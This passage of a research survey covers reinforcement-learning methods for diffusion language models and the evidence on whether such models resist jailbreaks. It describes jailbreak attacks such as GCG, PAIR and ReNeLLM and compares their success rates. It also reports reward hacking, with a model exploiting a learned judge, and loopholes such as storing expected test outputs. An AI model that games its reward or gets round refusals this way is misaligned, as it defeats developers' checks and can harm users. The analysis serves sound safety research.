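In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, in two stages. They believe they were the first to train such a model with policy gradients.

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions that include checks of intermediate results and backtracking from failed approaches. It uses the same loss as LLaDA's instruction tuning.

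The second stage is diffu-GRPO, an adaptation of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training autoregressive reasoning models. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and a program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i=R(y_i)-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R(y_j)$$

In Countdown, the program gives 1 point for an expression that uses exactly the available numbers and reaches the target, 0.1 for one that uses the right numbers but misses, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the numbers are 3, 8 and 20, the target is 44, and the model writes these four answers:

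| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 + 20 | 1 | +0.7 |
| 20 × 3 − 8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| (20 − 8) × 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 20 + 20 + 4 | 0 | −0.3 |

The average reward is 0.3. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely, including the last, which reaches 44 but uses the wrong numbers. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about the task from the group.

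To estimate how likely each answer was, diffu-GRPO hides the entire answer again and runs the model once. It reads off the probability of each token at its position and treats the tokens as independent, so the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Writing $\phi_\theta(y_{i,k}\mid c')$ for the estimated probability of token $k$ in answer $i$, training maximises:

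$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,k},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\lambda D\right],\qquad \rho_{i,k}=\frac{\phi_\theta(y_{i,k}\mid c')}{\phi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,k}\mid c')}$$

$|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ compares the model being trained with the "old" model that generated the answers. $D$ measures how far the model being trained has moved from the original one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for this. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how much one group of answers can change the model.

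For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the old model gave the multiplication sign in the first answer a probability of 0.30. If an update raises it to 0.33, the ratio is 1.1 and the token contributes $1.1\times0.7=0.77$. At 0.45 the ratio would be 1.5, but clipping limits the contribution to $1.2\times0.7=0.84$, so raising the probability further would not increase the contribution.

$c'$ is the prompt with some of its tokens masked. Diffu-GRPO masks each prompt token with a probability of 0.15 and draws a new pattern for every update, so the model never sees exactly the same example twice. This lets the developers reuse a group of answers for 12 or even 24 updates, where about two is usual. The reuse saves a lot of time because generating new answers by denoising is slow. Masking half or more of the prompt made training unstable.

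The one-pass estimate can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of a sentence that ends in "New York" or "Los Angeles", it gives "New York" a probability of $\frac12\times\frac12=\frac14$, although a model that fills the blanks in two steps writes it half the time. It also gives a probability of one quarter to "New Angeles", which that model never writes. In a reasoning problem, the estimate measures how likely the final number is when none of the reasoning is visible, whereas the sampler usually fills in that number after most of the reasoning.

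Training works anyway. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 256-token answers, the length used in training. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and the Sudoku puzzles are 4×4.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before d1 | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Worked solutions only | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Reward only (diffu-GRPO) | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
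| Both stages (d1) | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The largest gain was on Countdown with 512-token answers, from 16.0% to 42.2%. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Across four tasks and three answer lengths, diffu-GRPO alone beat the original model in all 12 comparisons, while training on the worked solutions alone beat it in seven. The solutions also changed how the model wrote. In 512-token answers, the versions trained on them sometimes went back to fix a mistake, which Zhao and colleagues think they learned from the examples.

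These scores are somewhat inflated because the team trained a separate model for each task and reported its best checkpoint. A single model trained on all four tasks did nearly as well. Reinforcement learning usually helped with programming, but on one benchmark with 512-token answers it lowered the score from 37.8% to 34.8%.

### Closer estimates

Later methods replace the one-pass estimate with something closer to the true probability. LLaDA 1.5 learned from comparisons between answers instead of scores. According to Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, it used 350,000 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Preference optimisation of this kind minimises:

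$$\text{loss}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\lambda\big[B_\theta(y^+)-B_{\text{ref}}(y^+)-B_\theta(y^-)+B_{\text{ref}}(y^-)\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$B$ is the estimated lower bound on an answer's log-probability, under either the model in training or a frozen reference copy. The loss falls as the trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does. The formula uses four noisy estimates, and LLaDA 1.5's method, variance-reduced preference optimisation, is designed to reduce the noise. Using the same masks for both models can reduce such noise, because a difficult pattern of masks then lowers both estimates and much of the error cancels.

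In *MMaDA*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) train a multimodal model of the same name with a method called UniGRPO. They object that d1 always hides the whole answer, which ignores the intermediate stages of denoising. UniGRPO leaves the prompt intact and hides a varying share of the answer, from a randomly chosen level up to all of it, so the model receives credit for good predictions both early and late in denoising. In mathematics, the reward is 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for the required format. For images, the reward includes a score for how well the picture matches the text.

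A lower bound works well for good answers, because pushing it up eventually pushes the true probability up. It works less well for bad ones. Suppose a bad answer has a log-probability of −10 and a lower bound of −12. Training could push the bound down to −20 while the true value stays at −10, and the model would write the bad answer as often as before. Wang and colleagues' method, SPG (short for "sandwiched policy gradient"), therefore uses an upper bound for answers with below-average rewards. If training pushes an upper bound from −9 down to −15, the true log-probability has to fall to −15 or lower, which makes the answer at least 148 times less likely. With both bounds in place, the training objective can never exceed the true one:

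$$\sum_{A_i\ge 0}A_i\,B_{\text{low}}(y_i)+\sum_{A_i<0}A_i\,B_{\text{up}}(y_i)\ \le\ \sum_i A_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid c)$$

The upper bound is hard to estimate from a few random maskings, so the best version of SPG averages the two bounds for bad answers. This makes training steadier but loses the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues also changed the masking to match how LLaDA generates text. They pick one block at random, leave the earlier blocks visible, hide the later ones, and mask only part of the chosen block. On Countdown, penalising bad answers helped far more than using both bounds rather than only the lower one. Averaged over three answer lengths, SPG scored 45.5% when it ignored bad answers, 67.1% when it penalised them through the lower bound, and 69.9% with both bounds. Replacing the block pattern with random masking lowered the score from 69.9% to 62.8%.

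The table compares the methods on 256-token answers. All rows but the last come from Wang and colleagues, who ran diffu-GRPO without the worked solutions and wrote their own version of UniGRPO. The last row gives the developers' own results for PACT, a 2026 method described below.

| Method | How it measures probability | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, no further training | | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
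| LLaDA 1.5 | lower bound | 80.5 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| diffu-GRPO | one pass, whole answer hidden | 80.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| UniGRPO | varying share of the answer hidden | 82.5 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| SPG | lower and upper bounds | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| PACT | exact probability of each step | 89.1 | 44.4 | 79.9 | 99.5 |

LLaDA 1.5 learned from preference pairs, not from these four tasks, so its small gains don't show that its training method is worse. The Sudoku scores are higher than in d1 because the prompts included three solved examples. Wang and colleagues also kept the solutions of the test puzzles out of the training set. A four-by-four grid has only 288 possible solutions, so a model could otherwise have memorised them.

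The gains from reinforcement learning are much larger on puzzles than on mathematics. All these runs start from the same pretrained model, LLaDA, which did badly on puzzles at first and so had more room to improve on them.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The methods so far estimate how likely the model was to produce a finished answer, but another approach follows the denoising steps that led to it. Wang and colleagues describe denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. Each choice depends only on the current state and leads to a new one. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward comes when the game ends.

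| | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt and the text so far | the prompt and the partly masked answer |
| Action | choosing the next token | choosing which positions to settle and which tokens to put there |
| Decisions in a 256-token answer | 256 | 128 in d1's set-up, with two tokens per step |
| Reward | after the last token | after the last denoising step |

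Let $x_t$ be the partly masked answer with $t$ steps left, $S_t$ the set of positions the sampler settles next, and $a_i$ the token it puts in position $i$. The probability of a whole path from masks to finished text is:

$$P_\theta(\text{path}\mid c)=\prod_{t}P_\theta(S_t\mid x_t)\prod_{i\in S_t}p_\theta(a_i\mid x_t)$$

Each factor comes from a pass the model already made, so summing over other orders is unnecessary. A policy-gradient method can therefore raise or lower the probability of the whole path or of individual steps on it.

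In the Countdown example, a sampler that fixes "20" in two different places has ruled out a correct answer. Plain masked diffusion can't undo this mistake, but DiffusionGemma can withdraw a token within the current canvas, which gives it one more kind of action.

Reinforcement learning treats a diffusion language model as making step-by-step choices, and it makes the choices that led to reward more likely. The intuition that diffusion models can't be agents assumed that they make no such choices because they settle their whole output together. But even a model that wrote its whole answer in one step would make one decision, and reward could still train it to make that decision for the sake of the outcome.

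The description alone doesn't show that a model has goals, since it applies equally well to a program that fills in letters at random. The methods also differ in how directly they train individual choices. Diffu-GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and doesn't use the path the sampler took.

### Rewarding the steps in between

A reward given only after the last denoising step doesn't distinguish useful steps from wasted ones. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, found that models trained this way often filled the early steps with repetitive text and worked out the answer near the end.

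They solve this by testing how much a partly written answer helps. They stop denoising at a random step, let the model finish the text several times, and calculate the share of correct results. They then subtract the share the model gets when it starts from only masks. If it solves a problem in two out of six attempts from only masks and in four out of six from the partly written answer, the steps up to that point receive a bonus of about 0.33. Only answers with an above-average reward receive the bonus, so promising steps that lead to a wrong answer don't get one.

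With 256-token answers, this raised diffu-GRPO's score from 31.3% to 52.0% on Countdown and from 12.9% to 20.3% on Sudoku. The gains in mathematics were two to three points and disappeared at some answer lengths. The training also led the model to reach answers earlier. When Xie and colleagues stopped denoising after 32 of 64 steps and filled in all the remaining tokens at once, the new model solved 27.3% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 6.6% for diffu-GRPO. Reward can therefore make early steps contribute more to the outcome. A goal-directed system needs this kind of looking ahead, though the outcome here is only a solved puzzle.

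Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, go further and train individual steps according to how much each improves the prospects of the answer. Their method, PACT, starts from the same ideal as the reward formula for energy-based models, in which the trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{R(y)/\lambda}$. It then works out what this ideal implies for a partly written answer $x$ and the next state $x'$:

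$$h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R(y)/\lambda}\mid x\right],\qquad P_{\text{new}}(x\to x')=\frac{h(x')}{h(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(x\to x')$$

The potential $h(x)$ measures how well the original model tends to do when it completes $x$. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability of taking the step, and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the ideal probability after training. A step that doubles the potential should become twice as likely.

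Suppose the original model completes a partly written answer correctly 20% of the time. It is equally likely to choose either of two next tokens, and it goes on to answer correctly 30% of the time after the first and 10% after the second. PACT's developers set $\lambda$ to 0.1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, correct completions then count about 22,000 times as much as wrong ones, so the potential is almost exactly proportional to the chance of success. The first token multiplies the potential by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, so the ideal model chooses them 75% and 25% of the time.

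Nobody knows the true potential, so PACT trains a small extra network to estimate its logarithm from the model's internal state. For a sample of steps on each path, it compares the change in the log-probability of the settled tokens relative to the original model with the rise in the estimated log-potential, and penalises the squared difference. The final reward anchors the estimates. They are closer to an average reward than to the exact potential, which Singh and Belilovsky accept as a practical compromise.

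PACT averaged 78.2% over the four tasks, compared with 74.5% for the best earlier method. Its lead over the next-best method is within the margin of error on Sudoku and about one standard error on MATH500, and another method scores higher on Countdown. AGRPO, which also trains on denoising steps, took 53.4 hours of chip time to reach its best score on GSM8K. PACT matched that score in 28.6 hours.

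PACT uses reward to train the choice of tokens but not the choice of positions. When Singh and Belilovsky also trained the choice of positions, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.1% to 87.7% in one version and to 88.6% in another. They suspect that the extra training in the first version distorted the confidence values that the sampler uses to schedule positions. Rewarding the model for its choice of positions therefore didn't help in this test, although the freedom to fill them in any order is often presented as what makes diffusion special.

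### Rewarding quality and speed together in DiffusionGemma

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls the model's last training stage sampler distillation and reinforcement learning. The model first writes answers using many denoising steps, and these runs serve as the model's own teacher for distillation. Each update then trains the model both to earn a higher reward, which covers helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and to produce text of the same quality in fewer steps.

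Without this stage, DiffusionGemma often began reasoning sensibly and then got stuck repeating itself when limited to 48 steps per canvas. The stage raised the model's combined score on science questions and programming by 10 points and increased its output from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. As the model became more certain during training, its stopping rule automatically ended the practice runs earlier. The developers found it worthwhile to continue training after the reward levelled off because the model kept getting faster.

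The two aims affect safety differently. Training for reward favours answers with particular results, while training to finish in few steps favours confident answers, whatever their content, and leaves the model fewer chances to revise them. A difference in behaviour between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 could come from either aim or from the earlier conversion.

DiffusionGemma can also learn from further rewards. Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026), in *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, trained it on mathematics, general language tasks and calls to software functions. They first had it imitate specialised versions of itself on text it had written. Then it wrote eight attempts at each problem, and a program decided what to do with them:

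- **Some right and some wrong:** reinforcement learning made the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
- **All wrong, but a specialised version succeeded:** the model imitated that version.
- **Anything else:** the program skipped the problem.

The training avoids the ratio of new to old probabilities that GRPO uses. When the team recalculated the same probabilities, the logarithms differed by about 0.1, enough to change a ratio by 10%.

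| Share of function calls correct, with 24 denoising steps | |
|---|---|
| Released DiffusionGemma | 53.6% |
| After imitation | 70.2% |
| After imitation and reward | 88.6% |

Only 10% of the function-calling problems produced both right and wrong attempts, but these problems accounted for most of the second gain. The total improvement was 35 points, far more than the four-point difference Google DeepMind measured between denoising and left-to-right generation on Tau2. The tests are different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training affects tool use more than the generation method does.

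Reinforcement learning also affected tasks the reward didn't cover. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose by 13.2 points when the model answered directly and fell by 0.7 points when it reasoned first. In mathematics, the model scored 2.8 points lower than after imitation alone. When Lu and colleagues repeated a closely related version of the training with a different random seed, the function-calling gain remained, but the mathematics score changed by more than two points.

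### Why arguments from pure prediction no longer apply unchanged

The argument for goal agnosticism relied on training that compares each prediction with real text, where an early guess can't make later ones easier. In reinforcement learning, the visible tokens are ones the model chose earlier. If an early choice makes a rewarded answer more likely, training reinforces that choice, whether or not a human writer would have made it.

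The reward formula shows how far this can go. Take a model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Ideal share of correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, the model's success rate on such puzzles depends very little on how often people solve them. The model still chooses among correct solutions roughly as it did before training, so its style may look much the same even though its choice of outcome has changed completely.

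Training on Countdown favours any internal process that produces correct expressions, including plain skill at arithmetic, so the trained model need not have a goal of solving puzzles in the outside world. The prompt sets the task, the episode lasts a few hundred tokens, and the reward depends only on the text. porby's warning was about heavy optimisation for rare and distant rewards, and short puzzles are far from that. Long agent tasks come closer, because the model must take many actions before it is rewarded, and more than one kind of goal would explain the same successes.

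None of this depends on denoising, because the same formula covers autoregressive models. Diffusion does change how accurately developers can carry out the training. An inaccurate probability estimate could leave a bad answer, including a harmful one, more likely than the developers intended.

### Tests for misaligned behaviour

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Xie and colleagues saw an apparent case when they tried replacing their own process reward with a learned judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score steps of mathematical reasoning. They gave the judge LLaDA's partly written answers every 16 denoising steps and added its score to the reward.

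On competition mathematics, the judge's score rose steadily during training while the share of correct answers fell. With 256-token answers, the model ended at 36.0% accuracy, compared with 37.2% for diffu-GRPO without the judge. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judge also often failed to return a valid number for half-written text, and the team replaced those scores with zeros, which may also have contributed. On school mathematics, accuracy was about a point higher with the judge than without it at the same answer length.

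Autoregressive models can exploit a learned judge too. But with a diffusion model, a judge trained on complete reasoning steps has to score text full of gaps, and it is more likely to make exploitable mistakes on unfamiliar input. Xie and colleagues' method avoids this problem by comparing the final answers of several completions, so it scores only finished text.

Rewards from simple rules can also have loopholes. In d1's training on school mathematics, a wrong answer could earn up to 2 of the 4 points by being a whole number in the right format. These points have no effect once every answer in the group earns them, because training uses only differences from the group's average. The programming reward was the share of test cases passed, which a program could raise by storing the expected outputs instead of computing them. Zhao and colleagues gave no reward to programs that loaded blocked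 modules, including those that control files, processes or network connections.

Scores on mathematics and puzzles don't measure deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in a model before and after fine-tuning. They applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

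Domingues and colleagues also warn that earlier tests can misclassify a loss of ability as misalignment. This matters particularly for diffusion models, whose output can turn into loops or malformed text when the sampler uses too few steps. It is unclear whether denoising makes a model more or less prone to emergent misalignment. Researchers could investigate this by fine-tuning DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 on the same narrow dataset, then testing DiffusionGemma with both denoising and left-to-right generation. If DiffusionGemma differed from Gemma 4 in both modes, that would suggest the conversion or the reward training was responsible.

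## Do diffusion language models refuse harmful requests more reliably?

Diffusion language models refuse many harmful requests, but existing tests don't show that denoising makes them refuse more reliably than autoregressive models. Several jailbreaks built for autoregressive models work poorly on diffusion models. Some researchers think this is because denoising filters out harmful text, while others think the attacks don't suit a model that generates text differently.

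Training seems to affect refusal more than the generation method does. Researchers gave four diffusion language models harmful requests without any jailbreak. On the same test, one model gave no harmful answers, while another gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests.

### Where the refusals come from

Chat models learn to refuse mainly from instruction tuning, where an example might pair a harmful request with the answer "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." When LLaDA's training hides the whole answer, the model has to predict the refusal from the request alone. An autoregressive model can learn the same refusal from this example.

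LLaDA had no reinforcement learning, so its refusals must come from instruction tuning or from its pretraining text. *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2025) notes that papers on the LLaDA family make few claims about safety training. Dream started from the weights of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 and then had its own instruction tuning, so it could have inherited its refusals from Qwen2.5 or learned them during that tuning.

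DiffusionGemma's refusals are easier to trace. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, its training began from the final released weights of Gemma 4, which had already been through chat training. DiffusionGemma therefore started with Gemma 4's refusals, and the conversion to a diffusion model could have preserved, strengthened or weakened them.

| Model | Possible sources of its refusals | Safety results from its developer |
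|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | pretraining text, instruction tuning | none in the paper that introduced it |
| Dream | Qwen2.5, instruction tuning | none in the paper that introduced it |
| Mercury | undisclosed | none in the Mercury paper |
| Gemini Diffusion | undisclosed | none on its product page |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4's chat training, later fine-tuning and reward | a summary without figures |

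Google's model card for DiffusionGemma, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, summarizes automated and human tests for child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google ran the tests without safety filters, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. The card reports "minimal policy violations", large improvements over Gemma 3, and few unjustified refusals.

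The card gives no numbers for these statements. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, and it doesn't compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, or denoising with left-to-right generation. It also refers to results "across all model sizes", but DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, so some of the wording may come from the Gemma 4 card.

### How a refusal takes shape

*GPO-V* (2026) describes two patterns of refusal in diffusion models that accept both images and text. In the more common one, immediate refusal, words such as "Sorry" appear in the earliest denoising steps. In progressive refusal, the answer starts with "Sure" or "Okay" and then turns into a refusal. An autoregressive model can also begin by agreeing and then refuse. In LLaDA, once "Sure" is fixed in place, the refusal has to come after it.

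The opening words tend to settle first in LLaDA too. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) had it answer 50 prompts drawn from a harmless and a harmful set, writing each 128-token answer in 32 steps. The average position of the newly settled tokens moved almost steadily from left to right, in nearly the same way for both kinds of prompt.

LLaDA was not adapted from an autoregressive model, so it can't have inherited this order from one, although a sampler that generates text in blocks would impose some of it.

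### Harmful answers to plain requests

*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four masked diffusion models on two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer when the researchers asked directly. A separate model judged the answers.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
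|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| Dream | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMaDA | 29.0 | 57.0 |

LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA share LLaDA's pretraining, but on JailbreakBench MMaDA gave harmful answers more than eleven times as often as LLaDA 1.5. Differences in their later training are the most likely reason. Dream refused most reliably of the four models. It is the only one derived from an autoregressive model, but its instruction tuning also differed from LLaDA's.

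A model can give few harmful answers without refusing often. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, scored answers in two ways. They counted the answers that contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and they used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was harmful.

They used plain requests and three automatic attacks. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request in response to the target's replies. AutoDAN-Turbo draws on a library of strategies that worked before, and ReNeLLM rewrites and disguises the request. These are the percentages on JailbreakBench:

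| Attack | LLaDA, no refusal phrase | LLaDA, judged harmful | Dream, no refusal phrase | Dream, judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| PAIR | 66 | 18 | 54 | 8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 66 | 12 | 24 | 5 |
| ReNeLLM | 97 | 63 | 82 | 11 |

Under PAIR, 66% of LLaDA's answers contained no refusal phrase, but only 18% of all its answers were harmful. At least 48% therefore contained no refusal phrase and weren't harmful. These answers might have declined in words that aren't on the list of refusal phrases, or they might have been vague, irrelevant or garbled, in which case the attack failed without a refusal.

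Some attacks produced fewer harmful answers than asking directly. MMaDA gave harmful answers to 57% of plain JailbreakBench requests, compared with 32% under GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which adds an automatically generated string of text to the request, and 1% under AutoDAN, another automatic attack. The altered prompts probably confused MMaDA rather than making it more cautious, since it answers most plain requests. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop in LLaDA, from 6% for plain requests to 2% under GCG.

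### Sixteen per cent against fifty

The main numerical evidence that denoising protects against jailbreaks comes from a GCG attack on LLaDA 1.5. GCG uses the target model's internal calculations to find text that makes a compliant opening, such as "Sure", more likely. He et al. report that the attack succeeded on 16% of JailbreakBench requests, compared with about 50% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B.

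The 50% figure comes from another research group's paper, and the two studies may have used different requests, judges and amounts of searching. The two models also had different pretraining and safety training, so even a perfectly measured gap between them wouldn't show that denoising caused it.

He and colleagues also made LLaDA 1.5 generate its text strictly from left to right, to bring it closer to an autoregressive model. The freedom to write in any order therefore can't explain the low success rate. The low rate could still come from generating several tokens per step, from attention in both directions, or from training.

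The attack may also have been little more effective than a plain request. He and colleagues found that LLaDA 1.5, with its usual sampler, gave harmful answers to 10% of the same requests without the attack. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so the attack's measured success rate of 16% is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 24%.

Other studies of LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 report very different results for GCG:

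| Study | Model | Source of requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaDA | AdvBench | 2% |
| He and colleagues | LLaDA 1.5, left to right | JailbreakBench | 16% |
| Gan and colleagues | LLaDA 1.5 | JailbreakBench | 21% |
| Gan and colleagues | LLaDA | HarmBench | 24.3% |
| Gan and colleagues | LLaDA | JailbreakBench | 27% |
| Gan and colleagues | LLaDA 1.5 | HarmBench | 28.3% |
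| Xie, Song and Luo | LLaDA, adapted attack | AdvBench | 33% |

The lowest and highest figures are for the same model, with requests from the same source. Xie, Song and Luo got 33% after adapting GCG to diffusion and aiming it at the first words of the answer. This fits Zhang and colleagues' preferred explanation that standard attacks fail because they were designed for another architecture. But the studies may have counted successes differently, so it isn't certain that adapting the attack caused the gap.

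The choice of judge can change a result even more. Gan and colleagues report a 74% success rate for the ReNeLLM attack on Dream with requests from JailbreakBench, while He and colleagues report 11%. Gan and colleagues judged success with Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies unsafe text, and He and colleagues used GPT-4o. Both groups report the same average harmfulness, 2.5 on a separate scale from 1 to 5. The answers may therefore have been about equally harmful, with the two judges applying different thresholds for a successful attack.

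He et al. also found that PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM succeeded less often on diffusion models than on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is much more capable than LLaDA or Dream, so when an attack gets past its refusals, GPT-4o is more likely to write something that a judge considers a full answer.

Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil behind the mask*, found that diffusion and autoregressive models resist ordinary attacks comparably well. This finding and the wide spread of the GCG results are good reason not to read the 16% as a general advantage of denoising.

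### The argument that each step makes the text safer

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the resistance they observed. As before, $x_t$ is the unfinished answer with $t$ denoising steps left, so $x_0$ is the finished text. They define its distance to safety as the probability that it is not safe:

$$D(x_t)=1-P(x_t\text{ is safe})$$

A distance of 0 means that the text is certainly safe, and a distance of 1 means that it is certainly unsafe. They then assume that every denoising step shrinks the distance by some factor $\alpha_t$ below 1:

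$$D(x_{t-1})\le\alpha_t\,D(x_t),\qquad 0\le\alpha_t<1$$

Suppose an attack disturbs the text when $t^*$ steps remain and leaves it at a distance of at most $\delta$. Applying the assumption once for each remaining step gives their proposition:

$$D(x_0)\le\delta\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_{t^*}$$

For example, suppose an attack leaves a 90% chance of unsafe text with 32 steps to go, and every step has the same factor:

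| Factor per step | Upper limit on unsafe answers | Guaranteed share of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 65% | 35% |

The proposition follows from the assumption, but the protection depends entirely on the size of the factors, and having every factor below 1 isn't enough. For example, if $\alpha_t=1-1/(t+1)^2$, each step shrinks the distance, but the product of the factors stays above one half however many steps there are. He and colleagues justify the assumption by comparing denoising to a process that moves towards typical, safety-trained text. The comparison is plausible for a model that usually refuses, but it assumes much of what the argument is meant to explain.

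The proposition also treats an attack as a single disturbance that later steps can gradually remove. In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker's text stays in the prompt and the model processes it again at every step, so the text can keep pushing the answer towards compliance until generation ends.

### Measuring the distance

To measure the distance, He and colleagues drew several samples from LLaDA 1.5 at each denoising step and calculated the share that contained no refusal phrase. This share, averaged over 100 JailbreakBench prompts under the GCG attack, fell as denoising progressed. They present this as evidence that the denoising steps suppress unsafe text.

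This can't be a fall in the chance that the finished answer will be unsafe, because that chance doesn't fall on average during generation. Suppose an unfinished answer has a 40% chance of ending up unsafe. The next step might raise the chance to 60% or lower it to 20%, with equal probability. The average is still 40%, because the original figure already accounts for both possibilities. The same holds for any sampler, including an autoregressive one.

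The measured distance could fall because the text becomes more coherent, not because the model becomes safer. For example, a model might be certain to refuse but equally likely to open with "I apologize" or "My apologies", both of which are on the list of refusal phrases. If it predicts the two words separately, half of the samples will read "I apologies" or "My apologize", which are not on the list. The measured distance is then 0.5, even though every finished answer will be a refusal. Once one word is fixed, the other can match it, and the distance falls to 0.

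The list is also a poor test of safety. It includes "illegal" and "As an", so an answer that gave harmful instructions and added that they were illegal would count as safe. The theory instead requires every token of a safe text to come from a dictionary of safe tokens, a definition that He and colleagues call a crude approximation.

They also estimated the shrinking factors and found that the products were well below 1 for attacks that mostly failed and close to 1 for attacks that succeeded. But they calculated each factor by dividing one measured distance by the one before it, so everything between the first and last measurements cancels out. If the distance goes from 0.9 to 0.6, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.18, the product is:

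$$\frac{0.6}{0.9}\times\frac{0.3}{0.6}\times\frac{0.18}{0.3}=\frac{0.18}{0.9}=0.2$$

The product depends only on the first and final shares of answers without refusal phrases. A failed attack usually ends in a refusal phrase, so its product will tend to be low whatever happened in the steps in between. The comparison therefore gives little independent support to the idea that each step removes harmful content.

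On LLaDA 1.5, the measured distance stayed high under the ReNeLLM attack, which He and colleagues take as the reason the attack worked. On the original LLaDA, however, their appendix shows the distance falling steadily under the same attack, yet ReNeLLM succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 64% on LLaDA 1.5. A falling distance therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a model will resist.

If refusal words usually appear in the earliest steps, as *GPO-V* describes, later steps have little to correct in those answers. In other answers, He and colleagues saw words such as "Sure" replaced by a refusal. With LLaDA's standard sampler, that can happen only if the sampler had not yet fixed the word. An autoregressive model also scores "Sure" as a possible first word before choosing another, but a record of its text doesn't normally include the rejected candidates.

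Wen and colleagues expect denoising to have the opposite effect. They argue that an autoregressive model can detect that an answer is becoming harmful and refuse to continue, while a diffusion model fixes several tokens at once and so has fewer chances to stop. Neither argument establishes how often models refuse in practice. Repeating the failed attacks on the same model with different numbers of denoising steps would be a useful test. A study by He and colleagues varied the number of steps, but only for an attack that already worked. In that study, harmful requests placed in harmless contexts got past the safeguards of several diffusion models, including Gemini Diffusion, which gave unsafe answers to five of the ten requests tested.

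### Can the sampler change refusals by itself?

In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) follow refusals step by step under autoregressive and diffusion sampling. They conclude that the sampling method plays a central role in refusals, separate from the model's learned representations, the internal patterns in which it encodes information. It doesn't follow that diffusion sampling is always safer.

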